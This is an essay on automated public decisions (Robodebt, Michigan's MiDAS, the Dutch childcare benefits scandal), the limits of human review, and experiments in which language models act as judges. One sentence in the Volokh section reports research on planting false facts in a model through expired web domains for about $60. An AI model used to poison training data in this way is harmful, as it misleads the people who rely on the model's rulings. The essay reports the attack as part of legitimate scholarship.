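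Michigan also made a version of the Australian mistake. According to a 2018 ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, MiDAS spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly across the weeks of the quarter.

The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Software alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). An investigator had also handled the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those, for a total of about 44,000 reversals. The often-quoted 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) came from an earlier look at only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so the 85% is a rate of false fraud accusations and doesn't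 mean that 85% of these people owed nothing.

It is not clear that the investigators roughly halved the error rate, because cases were not assigned to them at random and they may have received stronger ones. Staff also may not have brought fresh judgment, since the court found that they could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the software. In the file of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, steps that took only seconds were labeled as automatic processing, yet an agency witness believed that an examiner had made the decision.

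Outsiders noticed the problem because the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average (Michigan Public, 2015). Two professors took their concerns to the US Department of Labor, and in August 2015 the agency switched off the automatic fraud findings, which had run for less than two years. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommended decision, but the agency let the software decide alone. However, the same firm had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

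Michigan eventually paid $20 million to settle with about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). But claimants who sued the agency's supervisors personally lost because they hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sixth Circuit, 2023).

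### The Dutch officials who followed a score

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials still made the decisions. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and had staff check the riskiest. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

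The greatest damage came from a rule applied by officials. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit, even when the missing amount was small. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The harsh recoveries began years before the risk model was introduced, so the model can't have caused them all. But it helped determine which families came under suspicion.

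Lawyers for the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually exposed what had happened, and the government resigned in January 2021. By the end of 2025, the redress agency had assessed more than 69,000 applications from parents, according to a government letter to the Dutch parliament. Not every applicant was a victim, but those the agency recognised had received an average of €40,400. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services, blamed all three branches of the state for being blind to people and to the law, including the courts, where parents had gone for protection.

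### One mistake in every file

The disability judges in the earlier studies made scattered errors. If they get 50 of 1,000 claims wrong for 50 different reasons, correcting one barely helps an agency find the other 49. Software has an advantage when one bad rule causes all 50 errors, because an engineer who understands the first can search for the rest. This is how Australia could cancel its averaged debts as a group without holding hundreds of thousands of hearings.

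An automated mistake, though, spreads very quickly until someone finds it. Carney reports that Robodebt produced 20,000 debts a week at its peak, while staff working by hand had produced about 20,000 a year. Automation also removed the employees who might have noticed that a student's supposedly steady income made no sense.

Fixing a fault can be expensive even when the fault is easy to find. In Britain, the rules of a benefit called Universal Credit made some people's payments swing sharply because of the dates on which their wages arrived. According to Carney, the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

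People can also repeat a mistake if they all follow the same rule, as Dutch officials did with the repayment rule and Michigan's staff did with the logic trees. In those cases, a second person would have caught little unless they were free to question the rule.

### How review can add errors

Even a careful reviewer makes mistakes, and some will be in cases the machine decided correctly. Suppose a machine gets 10 of 100 cases wrong. A person then reviews all 100, correcting 6 of the 10 errors but overturning 9 of the 90 correct decisions. There are now 13 errors, 4 that the reviewer missed and 9 that the reviewer introduced.

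More generally, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if w, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, is below ce / (1 − e), where e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. If the machine gets 10% of cases wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 6.7%. That reviewer would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly overturned more than about one correct decision in 15.

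The limit depends heavily on how accurate the machine is. If it were wrong in only 2 of 100 cases, the same reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the sound decisions to correct more errors than they introduced. With a machine as bad as MiDAS, almost any review helps. If 85 of 100 fraud findings are false, a reviewer who corrects 60% of them and wrongly clears all 15 people who did commit fraud still reduces the errors from 85 to 49. So the case for reviewing every decision weakens as machines improve, unless the reviewers improve as well.

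This sum gives all errors equal weight, but the law often treats some as worse than others. If the machine's errors are false accusations of fraud, and the reviewer's errors let people escape a penalty they deserve, many legislatures would accept 9 of the reviewer's errors to prevent 6 of the machine's.

### What people do when they can override

Huq makes a similar point in Psyche, writing that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. He traces this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, but Meehl mainly compared clinicians with statistical formulas and didn't test people whose job was to correct a formula. More recent studies of bail decisions test this kind of review directly.

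Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied cases where bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

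On average, then, defendants would have been assessed more accurately, and perhaps been better off, if judges had left the recommendations alone. But a court could record how its judges' overrides turned out and leave the power to override with those who used it well. Even then, a defendant would get a useful review only if his case happened to reach one of those judges, which would make it a strange kind of right.

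*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines sentencing in Virginia, where the state had given judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The scores achieved so little partly because judges often treated young defendants leniently, even though young defendants tend to be high-risk.

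That leniency is a mistake if the only measure is an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. But judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they think them less to blame. They may have understood the risk and decided that something else mattered more. Overrides are easier to defend here than in bail decisions, because bail law mostly requires a prediction. The Virginia study also gives reason for caution about combining algorithms with human judgment. It found no effect on racial disparities across the state, but in the courts that seemed to rely most on the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for others.

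Solove and Matsumi share the pessimism about review. They write that people often do badly when they check a machine's output, and that nobody has yet produced a workable plan for combining human and machine decisions. But they think machines are also poor at making decisions about human lives, so they don't conclude that the machine should decide alone. Poor human review is a reason to doubt the review, but we can infer little from it about whether the machine deserved to be trusted.

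### Putting a person in the loop

Governments still require human oversight. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of it makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence, before using it, that the planned oversight works. As far as the published record shows, none of the three governments did anything like this.

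In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise the habit of answering every worry about an algorithm by adding a person. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering exercise of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". The lists suggest that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, but the combination creates its own problems, for instance when the person has too little time or authority to disagree with the machine.

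Their alternative is to regulate the whole system, as governments already do with railways and nuclear reactors. Lawmakers should first decide what the person is there for, which might be to correct errors, give reasons, treat the claimant with respect, take responsibility for the outcome or slow the process down. People usually complain when officials are slow, but slowness might have limited the damage in Australia. If somebody had needed ten minutes to look at each Robodebt notice, checking 20,000 a week would have taken more than 3,000 hours. The government would have had to send far fewer notices or hire a lot of people, who might have asked questions.

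### Who asks for a review

Most systems review a decision only when someone appeals. This ought to help, because people have more reason to appeal a wrong decision than a right one. In the earlier example, suppose 20 of the 100 people appeal, and 6 of them have had a wrong decision. The same reviewer corrects 3.6 of those errors on average and wrongly overturns 1.4 of the 14 sound decisions. Errors across the 100 cases fall from 10 to 7.8, whereas they rise to 13 if every case is reviewed.

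Whether human review corrects errors depends on who appeals. In 2020, the government cancelled A-level exams in England because of the pandemic and used a statistical model to set the grades, which largely decide university places. Huq argues in Psyche that individual appeals against such grades could favour better-off families, who have more money and confidence to bring them. If the model had been generous to wealthier schools, nobody there would appeal against a grade that was too high, and those families would also win more of the corrections. Some might persuade a reviewer to raise a low grade that was correct, which would increase the total number of errors.

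Huq offers no data for this, and the question became moot when the government dropped the model's grades within days of publishing them. After protests by students and parents, it used teachers' assessments instead. The change helped students who would never have appealed, but it also replaced one source of error with another, since teachers tend to grade generously.

The benefit cases do suggest that few people appeal. Carney calculates that about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached an external tribunal, or roughly 400 of 794,000. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases, about 7%, while people did not appeal another 62,784. Some claimants didn't know they could still object, because the agency had notified them badly. Carney cites research showing that complicated procedures are hardest for people with the fewest resources, but says nobody has yet demonstrated this for appeals in Australian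 social security, so Huq's worry is plausible but unproven.

### What a reviewer can see that the machine can't

Supporters of human review can fairly reply that counting corrected errors leaves out much of what review does. A claimant can give a reviewer facts that were never in the database. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said people often presented such facts at hearings, and judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. Some of those changes may have been wrong, given how much judges' decisions vary, but the agency accepted that new evidence explained many of them.

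Reviewing one person's case can also expose a fault that affects many others. By February 2017, tribunal reviewers had already found the error in some people's Robodebts and ruled in their favour. But the department didn't appeal against these rulings, which kept them from becoming widely known, and it went on averaging other people's incomes.

This part of the problem can probably be fixed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the main official inquiry, recommended that the government publish important first-level rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention. A new tribunal can now refer a recurring problem to ministers and department heads, and a department must report within three months on what it has done. Carney thinks this is a considerable improvement. In 2024, a ruling found that the department had apparently assigned a person's earnings to the wrong fortnights,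 and officials then suspended recovery of the affected debts. But nothing guarantees that a department will correct the underlying fault, and Carney doubts that so few appeals can ever be enough.

It is less clear that review makes anyone responsible. A reviewer can answer for a single file, but the people most at fault in Australia had designed the scheme or defended it to the Ombudsman. If a junior officer had signed each notice, their fault might have been harder to see. The National Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court and there wasn't enough other evidence.

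### Review under each right

The value of a right to a human decision may depend as much on when the review happens as on the reviewer's skill. Michigan's unemployment agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, a former claimant, who promptly protested. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refund while the matter was still open, and declared its findings void only nearly ten months after making them. The review got him his money back, but a right to contest would have helped him far more if the agency had been unable to collect until somebody had considered his protest.

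The failures in Australia and Michigan do only limited damage to the case for an optional machine ruling, because nobody there chose to have software accuse them. A claimant who can decline the machine, or go to a judge afterwards, is much safer. A duty to automate is harder to defend if the agency itself judges whether its machine is better than a human. Robodebt would have failed any honest comparison, but officials who were willing to mislead the Ombudsman might also have misled whoever ran the comparison.

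This evidence weighs most heavily against a ban on overrides. Such a ban would have stopped the Australian tribunal and the Federal Court from setting debts aside, and those rulings showed that the scheme was unlawful. The bail research still gives the ban some support, because judges who override a good prediction merely because they disagree with it usually make the result worse. A legislature could act on both findings by limiting the reasons for which a judge may depart from the machine's decision. If the disability claimant brings a new scan, or shows that the software applied the wrong legal test, a judge should be able to change the result. A change would be much harder to justify if the judge had read the same file and simply formed a different impression of her back.

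## Can language models decide legal disputes?

The disability claimant's appeal is almost entirely text: doctors' letters, reports on her scans, her work history and her own account of an ordinary day. If the agency wanted a language model to rule on it, staff would first write instructions telling the model to act as an administrative law judge and setting out the legal test. Under American disability law, that test has five questions. Is she earning more than the limit? Is her condition severe? Does it match one on the agency's list of conditions that qualify by themselves? If not, can she still do her old job? If she can't, could she do other work? The model could also send her written questions and add her answers to the file.

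The model processes the file as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the ruling is complete. Before the ruling, many recent models write out intermediate steps, such as comparing a doctor's limit on lifting with the demands of warehouse work. The finished ruling answers the five questions, gives reasons, and awards or refuses the benefit.

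Unlike a risk score, the model needs no table of old claims. It has already learned from a huge body of general text, including statutes, medical writing and published judgments, and it receives the legal test in words. Past outcomes still influence it, since the judgments record what courts decided. However, the agency gets no error rate. The designers of a risk score can check it against past cases they held back, whereas the agency would need another way to judge the model's rulings.

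### A blind competition

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed a test before any software could write a competent legal opinion. A program would compete against, say, ten average performers at the same job, and a panel of experts would mark everyone's work without knowing which was the program's. If the program did at least as well as the average performer, it would be an adequate substitute, however it produced its answers. The standard is average performance because courts can't fill every post with the best judges. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

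On questions of law, the panel would mark opinions by how persuasive they were. Volokh reasons that a program able to write a winning argument for either side could write both and adopt the more persuasive one. If the experts find the resulting opinion persuasive, they have in effect concluded that it is right. He would introduce such programs gradually, first as drafters and then, if judges consistently adopted the drafts, as decision-makers. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, use the term "simulated judgments" for an intermediate stage in which a model helps to produce the opinion but the judge keeps control of the result, so it is still a human decision.

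Current models might well pass Volokh's test. Salinas and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators preferred a language model's answers to those of professors, and flagged 3.53% of the model's answers and 12.06% of the professors' as harmful. The study was about tutoring, but it used the kind of expert comparison Volokh had in mind, in a field where questions can have more than one correct answer.

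It is less clear that passing would mean much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people marked models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 marked answers, the correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the model predicted the court's result was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sixty answers are too few to rule out a weak relationship, and comprehensive reasoning isn't quite the same as persuasive reasoning. Still, an impressive opinion seems to be weak evidence that a court would have reached the same result.

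Persuasive opinions can also contradict each other. The agency's Appeals Council found the rulings of even its most extreme disability judges generally defensible, although some granted several times as many claims as others. A panel of experts might likewise approve both an opinion awarding the woman her benefit and one refusing it. Volokh's test would not reveal the inconsistency unless the organisers entered the same case twice.

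Volokh limits the persuasion standard to law and its application, and says finding facts needs a different test. This limit matters here because the main dispute is a factual one about how bad the woman's back is. He also makes his proposal conditional on protecting the program from hacking, which may be hard. At a panel reported by Harvard Law School, one speaker described research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains and filling them with misleading material.

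### A war crimes appeal and a car crash

Experiments can test whether a model reaches the result that the law requires, which is a narrower question than whether it is persuasive. In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was a military leader convicted of helping another army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The outcome depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards those crimes.

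The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent in some files made such proof unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and in others made it necessary, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had joined a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant one who had mocked the tribunal.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It was more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and about 40% of the judges did. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so judges who departed from it weren't necessarily breaking the law.

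GPT-4o couldn't take in the whole file, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Some later models that read the full documents responded to sympathy, though one was harsher towards the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the relevant details, but this seems unlikely because those details were in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro also read the full documents, but it followed the precedent and sympathy had no effect on its decisions.

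In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more typical dispute than a war crimes appeal. It came from an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann with 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car crash, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law, as it then stood, capped damages for such harm at $250,000.

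The files differed in where the court sat. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the place where the crash happened, which is a clear rule. A South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people had lived, which was never the state where they crashed. The files also differed in where the crash happened and which of the two people was more sympathetic.

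OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs. Posner and Saran also ran the experiment on other models:

| Decision-maker | Share of decisions following the law |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Most of the gap between GPT-5's 100% and the judges' 52% comes from the cases under South Dakota law. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges (about 77%) followed the law. Under South Dakota's looser standard, only 22 of 48 reached the expected result, and Posner and Saran doubt that the standard required it. The standard lets a court weigh several connections with each state, and one judge gave sensible reasons for preferring the state where the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken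 place. The fairest comparison is therefore probably under the Wyoming rule, where GPT-5 was still perfect. But thirteen judges is a very small sample, and they had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

The experiment also gave GPT-5 little chance to make the mistakes most likely to hurt a disability claimant. The parties had supplied the relevant law, and an earlier judge had already found the facts, so GPT-5 didn't have to decide whether anyone was exaggerating their pain.

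### Should a judge ignore sympathy?

The straightforward reading of these results is that the best models judged better. Whether a man joined a reconciliation commission after a war has little to do with whether he helped commit crimes during it. A disability claimant who is rude at her hearing may be just as unable to work as a charming one, and she would benefit from a judge who ignored her manner.

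Posner and Saran mostly resist the conclusion that GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the war crimes appeal to 91 law students, who followed precedent and ignored sympathy much as GPT-4o did. By the same reasoning, the students would be better judges too. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

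This argument is weaker than it sounds because the experiment measured only a small part of a judge's job. Students may be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm and still be worse at running a hearing, assessing a witness or knowing when a precedent is out of date.

Posner and Saran have a better argument about rules that produce bad results. Legal realists hold that judges consider both the rule and whether the result is just or sensible, and that they sometimes should. In the crash experiment, 69% of judges chose Nebraska law, which let the victim recover everything, although Nebraska law was the expected answer in only 54% of their files. Perhaps they thought Kansas's cap on damages was unjust. That would not be an eccentric view, since fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind.

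Some of the judges, however, were simply confused. Of the 26 who departed from the expected result in South Dakota, 14 said the two people lived in different states. They relied on where the driver moved after the crash, but the legal test is where people lived at the time of the crash. This was a mistake rather than wisdom, and a machine that avoids it is an improvement.

Judges can also bend a rule openly or secretly. Two judges in the Wyoming version refused to apply the cap, citing a public policy exception. A higher court could consider that reason and reject it. In the war crimes case, sympathy appeared to affect the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. That kind of mercy is hard to defend as part of the law, because the losing side can't see it and so can't answer it.

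Telling a model to be merciful has had discouraging results so far. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. It noted the defendant's good works but still upheld his conviction. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice, while models instructed to follow one largely ignored the other.

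If later models behave the same way, whoever writes their instructions will settle a question that judges now answer case by case. An agency would presumably tell its model to follow the law. That instruction would not fully settle the case of the woman with the bad back, because the law requires a judgment about what she can still do.

### The same case, a different answer

Software picks each token partly by chance, so a model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely token.

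Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, got varying answers even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. They took 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, summarised the facts and both sides' arguments, and put each question to three models 20 times. Claude 3.5 did not always pick the same winner on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Small differences in how the companies' servers do arithmetic may be responsible.

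These percentages exaggerate the risk to any one litigant, because they include every question on which even one answer in 20 differed. If a model favours one side 19 times out of 20, two people with the same case would get different results only about 10% of the time. The test also used unusually close questions on which real judges had disagreed. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument, as there are between judges.

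Newer models appear more consistent. GPT-5 gave the same result in all 25 runs of each version of the crash case, even at a temperature of 1. Katz and Zamir found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's.

An agency can also reduce this kind of noise cheaply by running the model many times and following the majority. Suppose a model would award the benefit in 60% of runs on the woman's file. With 101 runs, her chance of getting it rises from 60% to about 98%. No agency could give her a panel of 101 judges. But the majority only shows which way the model leans. If it leans the wrong way, as it might for someone with an unusual condition, the extra runs make the wrong result almost certain.

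Repeating a question doesn't help much if the answer depends on its wording. The law professor Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each reworded 2,000 times, and found that the answers changed with the wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and didn't match people's. Stein and colleagues (2026) argue that models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because favourable experiments have given "brittle and frequently arbitrary" results.

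Sensitivity to wording is a bigger worry than random variation because the parties write much of what the model reads. If a small change of wording can alter the result, a claimant who has a skilled lawyer, or who can test drafts on the same model beforehand, has an advantage unrelated to the condition of her back. Good advocacy also influences human judges, but nobody can test an argument on an exact copy of a human judge first.

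The order of the evidence can also affect a model's judgment. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 simple criminal cases and varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgments and affected GPT-5.2's less, but better instructions didn't reliably remove the effect from either model. Judges are prone to the same mistake, but an agency could at least run each case through the model with the evidence in several orders and send it to a person if the results differed.

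The result in the crash case was more encouraging. When Posner and Saran changed the instructions to tell GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment, it still followed the law every time. But they tried only one alternative set of instructions, which is a weaker test than Choi's, which used thousands.

### The luck of the model

If one model replaced all judges, the outcome of a case would no longer depend on which judge heard it, but the agency would still have to choose the model. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked various models whether a company should break a contract when it would profit from doing so. On identical facts, one model recommended a breach 3.9% of the time and another 100%. They conclude that choosing a model means choosing a view of contract law.

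In the crash experiment, GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people had lived, whichever state's court it was supposed to be sitting in. This was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A Wyoming court that used it would have treated every litigant consistently but applied the wrong law. In a group of human judges, some would probably have noticed the error.

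The court would have found this out only by testing the model on Wyoming cases, so a good average across several kinds of dispute isn't enough. The test would also stop being valid once the supplier replaced the model with a new version.

### Dialect, race and other irrelevant traits

Bias is easier to test in a machine than in a judge, because a judge who is given a second version of a case may remember the first. In *TriBench-Ko*, a set of tests for court uses of AI in South Korea, researchers take a real judgment and make a second version that differs only in a protected trait, such as a person's gender, nationality or regional origin. They then ask the model the same question about each version. If the answers differ by more than random variation would explain, the trait must have caused the difference.

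In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models, including GPT-4, short texts in either African American English or standard American English, and asked them to sentence the writer for murder. The models chose the death penalty more often for writers of African American English, although the prompts did not mention race. Those models are now out of date, and dialect was the only information they had to distinguish the writers. The finding is still relevant to benefit claims, because many claimants write their own statements.

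Results for more recent models are mixed. In the crash case, where the sympathetic and unsympathetic people differed in occupation, family circumstances and wealth, none of the models showed a significant effect of sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for two human biases, crediting victims with better characters and giving extra weight to prestige. The models were modestly fairer than people overall, but they showed more bias towards victims than people did. Their answers also varied considerably between models and from run to run, and they sometimes refused to answer.

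The crash case may have been too easy a test of bias. When a clear rule dictates the answer, irrelevant traits have little room to influence it. They matter more when the decision-maker has to form an impression, for example when deciding whether to believe a woman who says she can't sit for more than twenty minutes. An agency that wanted to rely on a model to judge whether claimants are believable should test it on that task. It could submit hundreds of claimants' statements twice, once as written and once in standard English with the same content, and compare the awards.

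### China's reported AI judges

If any court system already let AI decide cases, its records might answer some of these questions. Journalists often suggest that China's courts do. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, 2022) places China at the forefront of using AI in courtrooms but notes that China's rules on the conduct of AI systems are among the least developed.

In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court told judges that AI may assist them but must not decide cases in their place, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference, and they remain responsible for the ruling. The Chinese programmes that Ferrari describes, in which software drafts judgments, are consistent with this opinion as long as a judge actually decides the case.

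The official rule can't show what happens in a busy court, where a judge may sign drafts almost unread. It would help to know how often judges change a draft before adopting it. If they rarely do, Volokh might take that as a reason to promote the software, but it could also mean that nobody is checking the drafts.

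## Is a person owed something that only a human judge can give?

Suppose a machine would decide a woman's disability claim more accurately than any judge. She could still have a complaint if the state owed her something besides the right result. Several arguments for human judges rest on such an obligation, so lower error rates for machines don't refute them.

### Being heard

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of ordering society because the person affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. Jeremy Waldron adds that the law shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) cite both in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* and raise the worry that speaking to a machine may not count as a hearing if the machine can't respond to reasons.

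A language model does respond to reasons in one sense. If the woman sends in a new scan, or points out that the examiner misread a letter, the ruling may change. Chen and colleagues doubted that machines understood what they processed, partly because of tests in which adding ungrammatical text to a passage cut some programs' accuracy from over 75% to 7%. Current models read far better than those programs did. The objection now has to be that a hearing requires a listener with a mind, however well the software replies.

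A judge who has been in pain may be better at assessing an account of pain, but that is no reason to prefer a human judge if the machine is more accurate anyway. The woman may also want recognition. Her employer and perhaps her family have doubted her, and she may want an official to listen and then say that he believes her. A machine can award her the money, but it is doubtful whether it can believe her. Going without this recognition would be a real loss for some claimants. It is harder to show that the state owes it to them, because a judge who grants the benefit on the medical evidence alone, without a kind word, doesn't seem to have wronged anyone.

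Huq looks for a right to take part regardless of the effect on the result, and finds it most clearly expressed in American criminal procedure. Defendants may choose their lawyer or represent themselves, even if they do worse. But most speak through a lawyer, and court rules tightly constrain those who speak for themselves, so he thinks the law protects the choice of a representative. This is not a complete answer, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer is still addressing a human judge. Huq is also unconvinced that a state's legitimacy depends on people's personal participation, though he admits he can't fully refute that view.

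A South African judge took the opposite view in *FJL v TGO* (2026), an urgent appeal about whether two children should stay at their private school. The acting judge whose decision was under appeal had written a judgment full of wrong citations and misattributed quotations, and had relied repeatedly on a case that didn't exist. Judge Opperman thought an AI system was the most plausible source of the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used one. If a machine had been the true decision-maker, Opperman wrote, this would have denied the losing party the constitutional right "to be heard by a Court".

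*The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, describes Opperman's remark as apparently the country's first judicial statement that machine adjudication would be unconstitutional. The remark isn't binding, because the case didn't depend on it. It also concerned a judge who might have secretly let a machine make a decision that the parties expected him to make, which would wrong them even if the machine decided well. A claimant who knowingly takes her case to a machine tribunal has not been deceived, and the constitutional provision allows for "another independent and impartial tribunal or forum" where appropriate. Still, Opperman wrote that judicial authority "must remain human", which would be hard to reconcile with such a tribunal.

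### Dignity and Article 6

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Farooqui points out in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* that the article doesn't say the tribunal must be human, and that European courts haven't yet had to decide whether it must. The drafters, writing in 1950, had no reason to mention it. Their silence could mean that they took human judges for granted, or that any independent and impartial body will do.

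Farooqui thinks Article 6 implicitly requires a human judge and wants the law to make this explicit. He cites Marcin Górski, who argues that a machine can't be independent because it remains a tool of those who build and control it. This is a serious objection to a system that the benefits agency could adjust whenever its budget was tight. But governments can pressure human judges too, as the dismissals of American immigration judges show. In both cases the remedy is to limit the government's control, and it isn't obvious that only a human judge can be protected in this way.

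In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley relies on dignity instead. She treats it as a principle for interpreting Article 6 and takes it to include protection from dehumanisation. A machine judge could dehumanise people by failing to hear them, or by denying them human judgment and empathy. She concludes that Article 6, read this way, strongly suggests a need to keep human judges "at the core of the judicial process". Lefley and Mimi Zou's *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) makes the same argument.

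A legal system can keep judges at its core and still let a machine rule first. The European Court of Human Rights has long accepted decisions by administrative bodies that don't satisfy Article 6, provided that a court with sufficient powers can review them. A machine's ruling on a benefit claim could perhaps be accepted on the same condition. In the UK Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos suggested that personal injury claimants might prefer an AI system's assessment of their damages to a two-year wait, especially if they could appeal to a human judge.

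Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations' expert on judicial independence, also says in UN Special Procedures' *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human ...". A person who can appeal to a human judge arguably has that access, though Satterthwaite may want more.

Huq distrusts arguments from dignity because the word has so many meanings. A 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used it in five different senses. Lefley's appeal to dehumanisation is more specific than most, but it is open to Huq's best reply, that officials who process people in bulk often humiliate them. The woman may have to tell a stranger how often she needs help getting dressed. The judge may have a long list of cases that day, or may dislike her. Huq thinks a machine that doesn't judge her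 as a person might protect her dignity better.

He presents this as plausible but offers no data on how claimants feel. Some would surely find it worse to describe their bodies to a computer and receive a verdict from it. But his reply shows that having a human judge doesn't guarantee dignity. A defender of human judges can accept this and ask for longer hearings and more courteous judges, but that would cost money, and the queue is already long.

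### Giving up the right

If dignity requires a human judge, it is unclear whether the woman can choose to do without one, because that depends on what dignity means.

Dignity may mean that nobody should treat a person as a thing, even if that person consents. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on a dwarf-throwing show, although the man being thrown wanted to keep his job. By the same reasoning, the law shouldn't let people waive their right to a human judge, even if a machine would serve them better, because their consent doesn't remove the indignity.

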